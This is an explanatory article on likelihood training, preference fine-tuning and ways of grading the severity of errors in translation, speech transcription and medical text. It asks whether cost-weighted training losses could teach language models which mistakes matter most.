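# Weighting Training by the Cost of Errors: Can It Teach Language Models Which Mistakes Matter?

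## In what sense does likelihood training treat all errors alike?

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one mainly through likelihood training, which repeatedly adjusts the model to make a vast amount of human writing more probable. This is convenient because nobody has to mark which parts of the writing matter, but it also means that the training objective has no term for harm. A wrong dose in a medical leaflet and a slightly odd adjective both count only as departures from the original text.

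Researchers in machine translation and speech recognition have long used objectives that include the cost of errors. They define a cost function, which specifies how bad it is to output one thing when another is correct, and apply it while training the model or choosing its output. Developers of chat assistants have mostly used preference fine-tuning instead, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns from their choices. Could error costs in the training objective teach a model some of what it learns from those comparisons? The most important case is the consequential falsehood, a false statement likely to cause harm by changing what a reader believes or does. The answer depends heavily on what exactly likelihood training fails to do, which people often overstate.

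### Predicting the next token

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score, then dividing by the sum of these powers so that the probabilities add up to one. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it.

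Training sets these probabilities against a reference, meaning the human-written or otherwise approved text that the model should reproduce. At each position the loss is

log loss = −log p(the reference token, given the tokens before it)

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. It is 0 if the model gave the reference token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The average loss over a corpus is the cross-entropy, and e to the power of that average is the perplexity. *Numeracy for Language Models* (Spithourakis and Riedel, 2018) explains perplexity as the number of sides on a fair die that would leave a guesser just as uncertain.

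The formula includes only the reference token, but training also affects the wrong tokens, because the probabilities must add up to one and raising one lowers the rest. The gradient (the slope of the loss, which training follows downhill) shows by how much. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is p − 1 for the reference token and p for every other token, where p is that token's current probability. Training therefore pushes down each wrong token's score in proportion to its current probability, regardless of anything else about the token.

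Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, derive the same fact in terms of reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and receives rewards. The log loss amounts to a reward of 1/p for the reference token and 0 for any other token, so a near-synonym of the reference gets the same reward as its opposite. The zero is a convention and can be changed. In one variant, Wu and colleagues gave a reward of −0.1 to wrong tokens outside the model's 100 most likely, and perplexity settled at about the same level as before. However, this variant distinguishes wrong tokens by their probability rank rather than their meaning.

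Developers use the same log loss in pre-training, on a huge general corpus, and then in supervised fine-tuning, on a much smaller set of demonstrations, typically prompts with good answers. The finished model can then generate text by sampling, which means drawing a token at random according to its probabilities, appending it and repeating. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead. Sampling at a temperature T below 1 falls between the two. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, which shifts the draw towards the likelier tokens.

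### Preference fine-tuning in brief

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual pipeline, which starts from a model that has had supervised fine-tuning. The model produces two answers to a prompt x, and a person picks the better one, y⁺, over the other, y⁻. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a number r so that σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) matches the probability that people prefer y⁺, where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximize the expected reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving its probabilities away from the starting model's. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the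 outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Under the penalised objective, the best possible model p has a known form: it multiplies each starting probability p₀(y | x) by e to the power r(x, y)/β and rescales. Turning that around expresses the reward as β log(p/p₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the pairs:

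DPO loss = −log σ( β log [p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Its gradient raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, more strongly when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. If a person has rejected "The drug is safe", training lowers the probability of that specific sentence, whereas the log loss is not aimed at it. A single comparison shows which answer is better but not by how much.

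### The complaint, and a small test of it

The standard statement of this complaint comes from Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, who were training models to summarise Reddit posts. They wrote that the likelihood objective makes no distinction between important errors, such as making up facts, and unimportant ones, such as choosing among synonyms. They gave this as one reason for training on human comparisons, and in their experiment people preferred the resulting summaries to those of a supervised model ten times the size.

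The claim is easy to check by hand. Suppose that after the words "The drug is", writers put "unsafe" 60% of the time and "dangerous" the other 40%, and that each word is one token. Three models each get this distribution wrong. The first puts 10% of its probability on a harmless misspelling, and the second puts 10% on "safe". The third puts all its probability on the two correct words, but in the wrong proportions.

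| Next word | Writers | Misspelling model | Reversal model | Synonym model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| dangerous | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| unsaffe | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| safe | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Expected log loss (nats) | 0.673 | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.778 |

The expected loss of the reversal model is −0.6 log 0.54 − 0.4 log 0.36, or 0.778 nats, and the misspelling model's loss is the same, term by term. A model that matched the writers exactly would reach the minimum of 0.673, which is above zero only because writers vary. If readers are given samples from the reversal model, one in ten will read that a dangerous drug is safe. The synonym model never produces a false sentence and only overuses one of two good words, yet its loss is the same to three decimal places. The gradient doesn't distinguish the reversal from the misspelling either, since the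 expected push against "safe" in the reversal model and against "unsaffe" in the misspelling model is 0.10 in both cases.

The loss depends on where the missing probability came from, but not on where it went. If the reversal model had taken its whole 10% from "dangerous", its loss would have been 0.788.

Statisticians call this property locality. A scoring rule grades a probability forecast against what then happened. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) call a rule local if the grade depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred, and strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected grade only by reporting the true probabilities. The log loss is the only rule that is both, apart from a constant multiplier and an added term that the forecast cannot affect. Locality is also practical, because the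 number of possible sentences grows exponentially with their length, and nobody can compute a grade that requires the probability of every sentence.

Giving up locality would not by itself make the score sensitive to meaning. The Brier score, another strictly proper rule, adds up the squared differences between predicted and true probabilities over all tokens, and it too gives the misspelling model and the reversal model the same score (0.0152). It would give a better score to a model that spread its 10% over ten different misspellings, but only because the squares of several small errors add up to less than the square of one large error. Shao and colleagues got better translations and summaries by applying the Brier score token by token, but the improvement did not come from information about which mistakes are serious.

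### Where the complaint goes too far

Because the log loss is proper, it has its minimum at the true distribution, and if the text is truthful, that distribution gives "safe" no probability. The strong complaint sometimes made against likelihood training, that it leaves a model free to mix falsehoods with facts so long as the prose sounds right, is therefore wrong. The reversal model's error puts its loss 0.105 nats above the minimum. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training removes both that error and the misspelling. A perfect model of truthful text would make neither mistake, so no one would need to tell it which was worse.

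Log loss penalizes an error much more heavily when the model is confident in it. Consider a yes-or-no task and a model that is equally confident in every answer, a simplification that *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) uses to study how loss and accuracy can diverge. A model that is right 90% of the time and always 99% confident has an average loss of 0.470 nats. One that is right 85% of the time and always 85% confident averages 0.423 nats, so the less accurate model has the better loss. Overconfidence is a real fault, and log loss penalizes it heavily, but it does not measure severity, a graded judgment of how much an error misleads or harms.

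So training that ignores the seriousness of errors does harm when a model cannot be perfect, for example because it has too little capacity. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, illustrate this limit with old trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model must give "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in the same two words. Over the two sentences, it will be wrong at least half the time. When some errors are unavoidable, training with log loss settles which ones remain according to how frequent and predictable they are. It penalizes a wrong pronoun and a wrong drug name equally if they are equally common and equally hard to predict.

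Limited data causes the same problem, though less obviously. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that exactly matched its training distribution would avoid errors. But matching it exactly would take a prohibitive amount of text, and so would coming close when the facts are arbitrary. For example, no pattern connects a person's name to their birthday, so a model can learn the birthday only if it appears in the training data. The researchers prove that for facts like these, the error rate after pre-training is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the training text is true.

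Their argument relies on calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies. If a model were miscalibrated in the relevant way, rescaling its probabilities would lower the log loss, so a model that has reached a minimum has little of that miscalibration left. Suppose a calibrated model never learned a certain person's birthday but did learn that obituaries give one. It spreads its probability over 365 dates, which is a calibrated forecast of what an obituary writer would put. But if the program draws one of those dates and prints it as an answer, the answer is false 364 times in 365. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no such errors, but its log loss would be very high because writers seldom put that. When the reference text contains a date, log loss treats probability on "I don't know" exactly like probability on a wrong date.

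Some of the training text is also untrue. If 5% of writers call the drug safe, the log loss is lowest for a model that gives "safe" a probability of 0.05, and a model that gave it zero probability would have an infinite loss. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. Developers may well want a model to represent the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Stiennon and colleagues list the pressure to cover low-quality demonstrations as a separate problem from the indifference to kinds of error. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020) shows that a few invalid references are enough to degrade what a model writes. Bad examples can influence training more than good ones because a reference that a sensible model gives a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 nats to the loss, about eleven times as much as an ordinary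 "unsafe" at 0.54.

Finally, propriety does not determine how to turn probabilities into a single output. Greedy decoding from the reversal model always produces "unsafe", which eliminates the error. Plain sampling produces "safe" one time in ten, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 does so about one time in 43. But choosing the most likely word is not always safe. If the evidence is mixed, a model might give "safe" 45%, "unsafe" 30% and "dangerous" 25%. Greedy decoding would then output "safe", although the two warnings have a combined probability of 55%. Sampling a long answer adds another problem, which Stiennon and colleagues also list. During training the model predicts each token after human text, but in use it continues from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes.

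### A few tokens against many

All of this concerns one position in a text. Across a whole document, conventional training also gives every token the same weight, as Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) point out in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*. Only a small minority of those tokens can turn a statement from true to false.

Overall perplexity can hide a large difference in how well two models predict numbers, because numerals are a small share of tokens. They made up 4.3% of tokens in the clinical records that Spithourakis and Riedel collected from a London chest hospital, and about 4% in scientific papers. Two of their models had nearly equal perplexity on the words of the clinical records. On the numerals, after a correction for unknown tokens, the weaker model had a perplexity of 496 and the stronger 226, and the median error in the predicted value was 25% for the weaker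 and 14% for the stronger. Their overall perplexities were 6.05 and 5.88. The models were small recurrent networks, long out of date, but overall perplexity is still averaged over all tokens in newer models.

Numerals are hard to predict, so each one carries a large loss. They made up only 4.3% of tokens but accounted for about 15% of the total loss in the weaker model. Log loss therefore does put pressure on difficult tokens, but it ignores the distance between numbers. If a man is 1.75 metres tall, 1.76 metres and 999 metres are equally wrong as tokens.

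*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same imbalance in a retrieval test, where a model must look up a number in a long list and report it in a sentence. Nearly all of the sentence is boilerplate that follows from the question. Perplexity on the number's tokens tracked accuracy closely, but perplexity on the other tokens hardly did. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens depended strongly on distant context.

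Averaging can hide a decisive error almost entirely, as Veličković and colleagues prove for Transformers, the network design behind most current language models. Their task is to copy a string of zeros and ones. If a model copies some string at every length with near certainty, then at long enough lengths there must be another string that it fails to copy, even though its average log loss on that string is arbitrarily close to zero. They tested this with a row of zeros and the same row ending in a one, on a small purpose-built network and on Google's Gemma 3 4B. As the rows grew longer, the probability of copying the final one collapsed and the two average losses moved closer together, though with more noise for Gemma. In their analysis, the gradient on the miscopied string also shrinks towards zero, so training does little to correct the error that the average hides from developers. The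 theorem covers only very long strings and one artificial task, so it gives little basis for estimating a failure rate in ordinary prose.

Negation is an everyday counterpart of that last digit. Between 22.6% and 29.9% of sentences in online reviews, conversations and books contain a negation, according to figures in Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*. The estimate for Wikipedia in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) is about 9%. If sentences average about twenty words and each negated sentence has one negation word, such words make up between 1% and 1.5% of the text even at the higher rates.

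Many of those words don't change anything important, either. Hossain and colleagues counted a negation as important only if removing it would change the correct answer to the task. In one benchmark, where a system decides whether a sentence answers a question, 97.7% of negations were unimportant by this test. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.92 on the examples with unimportant negations and 0.67 on those with important ones. On a corpus like that one, a rule that gave every "not" more weight in training would put nearly all of the extra weight on unimportant negations.

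## How is the seriousness of an error measured?

To improve on a blanket rule for every "not", a cost function needs a grade for each error based on how much it misleads or harms. Translators, doctors and AI models have all supplied such grades, but an error that is major on one scale may be trivial on another.

### Points for translation errors

In machine translation, the usual scale comes from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for marking errors in translated text. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) set out a version that WMT, the field's annual competition, later used. A professional translator reads each segment (usually a sentence) in the context of its document and highlights up to five errors. Each error gets a category, such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and a severity. Major errors are real mistakes in meaning or grammar,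 minor errors are smaller imperfections, and neutral marks are for matters of taste. The segment's score is the sum of the points below, averaged over annotators, so 0 is perfect and 25 is the worst possible.

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Non-translation (a segment too garbled to mark individual errors) | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral mark | 0 |

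Suppose a German leaflet tells patients not to take some tablets on an empty stomach. One translation reads "Do not take these tablets on an emtpy stomach" and another reads "Take these tablets on an empty stomach", both without a full stop. Each has two errors, but the first scores 1.1 (1 for the misspelling and 0.1 for the missing full stop), while the second scores 5.1 because reversing the instruction counts for 5. The scheme still has limits, since a translation with five misspellings and the right instruction would score 5, almost the same as the one that reverses the instruction.

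Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors without measuring harm. They tried weights from 1 to 10, resampled their data to see how stable the resulting ranking of translation systems was, and settled on 5 as the best compromise between stable rankings and telling systems apart. The MQM standard recommends 10. Many versions of MQM also have a "critical" level above major, which Freitag and colleagues dropped because its definition often depends on the context and they expected annotators to disagree about it. A wrong dose and a wrong football score therefore both get 5 points. The researchers do give a punctuation error the full 5 points when it changes the meaning, as when a translator leaves the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma".

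Grading errors this way changed the rankings in the WMT translation competition. For English to German, WMT's raters had placed a human translation with deliberately free wording last out of ten. The MQM annotators placed it third, behind only the two other human translations. Severity also depended heavily on the kind of error. In the English-to-German translations, 24% of accuracy errors were major, compared with 2% of fluency errors. In the Chinese-to-English translations, the figures were 69% and 11%.

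Even trained professionals differ in how strict they are. Among six annotators for Chinese with similar workloads, the harshest gave an average of 6.27 penalty points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports pairwise agreement between MQM annotators of about 0.58 for German and 0.41 for Chinese, which is still better than with simpler rating methods. Averaging over many segments partly offsets these differences. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking would take about 950 ratings per system for German and 3,700 for Chinese.

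So much professional annotation is expensive, and researchers have trained models to imitate it. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *XCOMET*, built one that reads a translation alongside the source text, a reference, or both. It tags each word or piece of a word as OK, minor, major or critical. Neighbouring pieces with error tags form a single span, which takes the worst tag among them. The spans then give a score between 0 and 1:

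penalty = minor spans + 5 × major spans + 10 × critical spans

score = 1 − penalty/25, or 0 if the penalty exceeds 25

If xCOMET marked the reversed instruction as one critical error, this score would be 0.60, while a single minor misspelling would give 0.96. The final rating combines this score with three overall scores from the same network. Guerreiro and colleagues trained xCOMET on about a million overall quality ratings and 176,000 MQM samples. Critical errors are rare in such data, so they added artificial ones, for example by replacing a translation with a random sentence.

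xCOMET does not mark errors in quite the places that people do. Its spans matched those of human annotators with an F1 score of only 0.28 for the larger version, slightly above the 0.26 that GPT-4 reached. But it is good at noticing blatant errors. The researchers took sentences in which it had found no errors and corrupted them. The larger version missed 0.2% of altered negations in translations from Chinese and 4.9% in translations from Hebrew, and it missed 2.9% and none of the altered numbers. It did worse when they replaced a stretch of text with other plausible words, missing 17% of those errors in the Chinese set. Severity tags of this kind can also supply weights for training, and the weights would then inherit these blind spots.

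### Word error rate and clinical harm

Word error rate, the standard measure in speech recognition, is the number of words that a transcript inserts, drops or substitutes, divided by the number of words spoken. It weights all errors equally, regardless of severity, so dropping "um" raises the rate as much as dropping "not".

Researchers have long known that word error rate can be a poor guide to usefulness. In 2013, Favre, Cheung and colleagues described an experiment in *Automatic Human Utility Evaluation of ASR Systems* in which 98 people played a newly hired manager catching up on design meetings. They had 25 minutes per meeting to find out what the team had decided, using a video and a clickable summary. Some summaries came from accurate transcripts and others from automatic ones with average word error rates between 27% and 49%. The correlation between word error rate and people's success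 at the task was almost zero, at 0.017. However, participants could listen to the recording, and some were better than others at finding decisions, so the result partly reflects how well people work around a bad transcript.

Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, asked two clinicians to compare what patients had said with faulty automatic transcripts. The 298 utterances came from follow-up calls after cataract surgery and from mock consultations with family doctors. For each one, the clinicians judged whether reading only the transcript would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. They answered 0 for no change, 1 for a change with minimal clinical impact, and 2 for a change with significant clinical impact.

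Word error rate had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with the clinicians' final grades, where 1 would mean that both ranked the utterances in the same order. In one consultation, a doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient began the answer with "Not throat", but the transcript had "not so". The utterance's word error rate was only 12%, but the clinicians gave it a 2 because a closing throat can be a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction. Another patient, asked about nausea, had "been feeling fine actually", which became "it's sitting fine actually" in the transcript. That utterance had a word error rate of 33% but a grade of 0.

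Automatic measures that compare meanings did better, with correlations of up to 0.42. Ellis and colleagues included only utterances with errors and deliberately added badly garbled ones, so the low correlations show how well these measures rank faulty transcripts, not whether a perfect transcript is safer than a faulty one.

The gap also shows up in the notes that AI systems write from transcripts. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added background noise to 272 recorded consultations with actors as patients, and kept the note-writing model the same. GPT-5.2 then graded each note from 1 to 5 against a list of facts that physicians had checked, and the researchers counted grades of 1 and 2 as unsafe. The mildest steady noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points, to about 17%, but doubled the share of unsafe notes from 13.6% to 27.2%. In one transcript, the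 three or four flights of stairs that a patient could climb before getting breathless became three or four steps. Somewhat louder noise led to a slightly lower share of unsafe notes, 25.7%. Because an AI model did the grading, these rates are less certain than rates based on doctors' own judgments would be.

The two measures sometimes rank systems in opposite orders. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* compared commercial tools that write up consultations. One platform averaged 20.9 transcript errors per case and another 6.5, but the first had fewer potentially harmful errors in its finished notes (1.4 against 2.6). These counts varied a lot between cases. On average, only about a fifth of transcript errors carried over into the notes.

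One simple improvement is to count errors only in words that matter. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) computes word error rate over a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. This needs no human or AI judge, so anyone can reproduce the score exactly. However, *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of the field, found clinically significant mistakes in drug names, measurements, negation, and left and right. A list of medical terms helps detect wrong drug names, but not a change from "no fever" to "fever".

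An error's seriousness also depends on whether the reader can spot it. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* includes this in its scale from 0 to 3. A transcript with "the upper left K9" gets a 2, because the meaning has changed but any dentist will see that something is wrong. A transcript with "upper left canine" where the dentist said "upper right canine" gets a 3, because it reads normally and someone may treat the wrong tooth. Large language models produce fluent text even when they are wrong, so many of their errors are also hard to spot.

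### Severity in what language models write

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from mock consultations, sentence by sentence, and grade the errors. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

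Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 1.47% contained a hallucination, meaning something the consultation did not support, and 44% of these were major. The notes also left out clinically relevant content from 3.45% of the 49,590 transcript sentences, and 16.7% of these omissions were major. A hallucination was therefore much more likely to be major than an omission was, but there were 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. A cost function that counted only false statements would miss most of the major errors in these notes. The rates are averages over 18 experiments, most of which tested different prompts and workflows, so they don't describe any one product.

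Asgari and colleagues then graded the harm that major errors could cause. Their scale runs from "minor", for inconvenience or a slight injury to one patient, to "catastrophic", for several deaths or permanent life-changing injuries. A single death ranks one step lower, as "major". The study therefore uses "major" in two senses, and neither matches the meaning of a major error in MQM.

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to measure the seriousness of errors in general knowledge. Wang put 10,000 questions, covering eight subjects and five levels of difficulty, to each of 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. AI judges scored every answer from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. A wrong middle name scores 1, and the wrong year for a major event scores 2. An answer whose central claim is wrong, such as one that cites the wrong law, scores 3. An answer scores 4 if it invents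 much of its content, such as a court case or a book, without any sign of doubt.

Wang summarises each model's errors with a formula from the study of earthquakes, in which small events far outnumber large ones:

log₁₀(number of errors with severity m or higher) = a − b × m

The slope b describes how quickly errors become rarer as they get worse. Each additional point of severity makes errors ten times rarer if b is 1, but only 4.5 times rarer if b is 0.655, so a larger share of the model's errors are bad ones at the lower slope. Wang looked for pairs of models whose error rates were within five percentage points of each other but whose 95% confidence intervals for b did not overlap. Wang found 85 such pairs out of 210 using what Wang calls human-consensus scores, and 31 using the AI judges' scores.

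The smaller number is safer because Wang describes three people rating only 519 answers, from 15 of the 21 models, which is too few to estimate slopes for all 210 pairs. The human ratings were fairly reliable. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when differences in scores reflect only differences between answers, was 0.85 for the average of the three raters and 0.66 for a single rater. For the AI judges, it was 0.55 for the average of two and 0.37 for one. A person checked 340 answers that the judges had given a 2 and found that a third deserved 0 or 0.5. This share ranged from 15% to 55% depending on the model, so some apparent differences between models may come from the judges' errors.

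The slope is also a questionable summary. Wang's main example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both got 58.6% of questions wrong. Their slopes, 0.655 and 1.122, suggest that DeepSeek's errors were much more severe, but the two models had almost identical rates of answers scoring 3 or higher, about 4,260 per million questions. The slopes cover different ranges of errors because Wang fits each one only to errors above a cutoff, which the method chooses separately for each model. In the full results, DeepSeek's slope covers all of its errors, while Ministral's covers only those scoring 2.5 or more.

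Counting severe errors shows more clearly that models with similar error rates can differ in how serious their errors are, at least as AI judges rate them. Llama 3.1 8B and Kimi K2 were both wrong about 61% of the time, but the judges gave a score of 3 or higher to 9,750 of Llama's answers per million and 5,003 of Kimi's. These rates are based on roughly 39 and 20 actual answers. Across all pairs of models with similar error rates, 58 differed significantly on this measure.

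The cutoff matters even more for Wang's claim that larger models make worse errors when they fail. The correlation between size and slope was −0.56 with separate cutoffs, which supports the claim, but +0.84 with a fixed cutoff of 1.5, which suggests the opposite. Some of the smallest models also had by far the most answers scoring 3 or higher, more than 50,000 per million. Wang preregistered several predictions, and some failed clearly. For example, errors on easy questions were supposed to predict how many severe errors each model made on hard ones. The correlation was 0.44, below the required 0.75, and only four of the 21 predicted counts were within a factor of 1.5 of the true count.

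ERRORQUAKE's scale measures how false and how confident an answer is, which is different from how much harm it does. A made-up novel can score higher than the wrong law in a legal question. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, takes nearly the opposite approach and ignores truth altogether. Doshi's score for medical answers looks for risky phrases, such as instructions to stop a drug, doses, or advice about emergency care, and gives each a weight chosen by hand:

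score = (sum of the weights of risky phrases present) / (1 + log(1 + length in tokens))

A phrase with a weight of 2 adds about 0.49 to the score of a 20-token answer but only 0.32 to the score of a 200-token answer, even though a patient may act the same way after reading either.

Doshi tested this score mainly on three small models from Google's FLAN-T5 family, using 200 artificial patient questions. Urgent advice appeared in 33.5% of the largest model's answers and 0.5% of the smallest model's, which raised the largest model's score. But in one of the sample questions, someone who has had chest tightness and shortness of breath for hours asks whether to wait it out at home. Telling that person to go to hospital is probably the best answer. Doshi says the score cannot judge correctness and intends it only for comparing models. If it were used as a training penalty, it would discourage good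 urgent advice along with bad, and it would not penalize a false statement that contained none of the listed phrases.

### From grades to costs

All of these scales separate slips from errors that mislead, and most treat a lost negation or a wrong number as potentially serious. But a weighted loss needs numerical weights, which an ordering doesn't provide, so somebody has to decide how many minor errors are as bad as one major error. Suppose a system can produce a page with one major error or a page with seven minor ones, and each minor error counts for 1 point. The first page is better if a major error counts for 5 points, and the second is better if a major error counts for 10. Freitag and colleagues chose between such values to get stable rankings, while Ellis and colleagues' grades of 0, 1 and 2 give only an order. Asgari and colleagues' scale runs from a moment's inconvenience to several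 deaths, so a ratio of ten to one between the top and the bottom is far too small.

The right ratio also depends on who is reading and why. In their instructions, Ellis and colleagues give the example of a transcript that wrongly says an occasional smoker also vapes. They grade the error as minimal because the doctor still learns that the patient smokes. The same error might matter a great deal to someone studying vaping. It is usually unclear which kind of reader a general-purpose chatbot is serving, so any fixed severity weight is an average over readers whom the same error would affect very differently.

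People also disagree about the grades. Ellis and colleagues' two clinicians gave the same grade 79% of the time. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.54. They mostly disagreed about whether a difference in wording had minimal impact or none. Agreement was easier at the extremes. On 50 test cases, one clinician's grades matched the final ones with an F1 score of 0.89 for no impact and 0.70 for significant impact, but 0.29 for minimal impact.

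This suggests using a few broad levels, which people can apply more consistently. But broad levels can lose the information that a finer scale was meant to add. In Wang's pilot study, the one human rater reliably distinguished only six of the nine levels. Yet when Wang merged the nine levels into five, the new ranking of models by slope had a correlation of just 0.16 with the original ranking.

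## Should error costs enter the training or the final decision?

Suppose everyone agrees that wrongly calling a drug safe is 50 times as bad as wrongly calling it unsafe. Developers can build that ratio into the training loss, which makes the model more likely to answer "unsafe", or they can train without it and apply it only when choosing an output. Researchers have argued over this choice for decades, mostly for classifiers, which pick one label from a short list. A language model also picks its next token from a list, though a very long one, so much of the argument applies to it too.

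### The rule of least expected cost

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a cost matrix, a table with a row for each possible output and a column for each possible truth. For the drug, it might look like this:

| | The drug is unsafe | The drug is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Output "unsafe" | 0 | 1 |
| Output "safe" | 50 | 0 |

The best output is the one with the lowest expected cost, given the input x:

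expected cost of output i = Σⱼ p(j | x) × cost(i, j)

If the probability that the drug is unsafe is p, then "safe" has an expected cost of 50p and "unsafe" has an expected cost of 1 − p. These are equal when p is 1/51, or about 2%, so the program should output "unsafe" whenever p is higher than that. More generally, if correct outputs cost nothing, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. Multiplying the matrix by a positive number, or adding the same number to every entry, doesn't change any decisions.

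Acting as if something is true can therefore be right even when it is probably false. In the earlier case of mixed evidence, a model gives "safe" 45%, "unsafe" 30% and "dangerous" 25%. Greedy decoding outputs "safe", at an expected cost of 27.5. Either warning has an expected cost of only 0.45 if the matrix counts both as correct when the drug is unsafe. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding applies the same rule to whole sentences.

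Costs can also vary from case to case. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. If the bank approves a payment, it loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if the payment is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23%, but a $5,000 payment if it is above 2.3%. If the estimated probability is 10% for both, the bank should approve the $50 payment and refuse the $5,000 one.

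A carelessly designed matrix can lead to absurd decisions. If one row's penalty is no higher than any other row's in every column, the program can always choose that row. For example, a matrix with no penalty for "ask your doctor" would make that the best reply to every medical question.

### Moving the costs into the training data

Elkan also worked out how to change the mix of training examples so that a program that ignores costs still makes cost-sensitive decisions. Such a program picks the more probable label, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. To get the effect of a threshold t for "unsafe", developers multiply the number of "safe" examples by t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 1/51, this factor is 1/50, so they can keep one "safe" example in 50, or keep them all and give each a weight of 1/50 in the loss. Giving every "unsafe" example a weight of 50 instead has the same effect, apart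 from the overall scale of the loss.

Zadrozny, Langford and Abe (2003), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting*, extended this to costs that differ between examples. They proved that if each example is weighted in proportion to the cost of getting it wrong, the classifier with the lowest weighted error also has the lowest expected cost. For learning methods that don't accept weights, they kept each example with a probability proportional to its cost. If a missed fraud costs its full amount, a $5,000 fraud is 100 times as likely to stay in the training set as a $50 one. Weighted losses for language models use the same basic method.

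Elkan nevertheless advised against rebalancing for the methods he examined. He recommended training on the data as given and applying the costs to the resulting probabilities. A Bayesian classifier of the kind he describes learns a separate description of each class, so changing the mix of classes changes little besides their assumed frequencies. A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of tests, and rebalancing has little effect on which tests it uses. These reasons apply to those methods, but a neural network learns differently.

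### What a weight does to the ideal model

In a language model, the weight multiplies the log loss of each reference. For input x and reference y, the weighted loss is

weighted loss = −w(x, y) log q(y | x)

where q is the model's probability. If p(y | x) is the true frequency of y after x, the average loss for that input is

−Σᵧ w(x, y) p(y | x) log q(y | x)

The products w(x, y) p(y | x) don't generally add up to one, but dividing each by their total Z(x) makes them a probability distribution. The average loss is then Z(x) times an ordinary log loss measured against this new distribution. Since log loss is lowest when the model matches the distribution that supplies the references, the ideal model is

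q(y | x) = w(x, y) p(y | x) / Z(x)

A context weight depends only on x, so it appears in both w and the normalizer Z(x) and cancels out, leaving the ideal model the same as without weights. For example, multiplying the loss on every medical leaflet by ten would make no difference to a model that could learn everything perfectly.

Real models have limited capacity, data and training time, so a context weight can decide which errors remain. The earlier trigram model had to give "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities whether the sentence began with "She" or "He". If the two sentences are equally common, the log loss is lowest when each pronoun gets 50%. If the sentence with "She" has three times the weight of the other, "her" gets 75% in both. The model still can't be right about both sentences, but it does better on the one that the developers marked as important.

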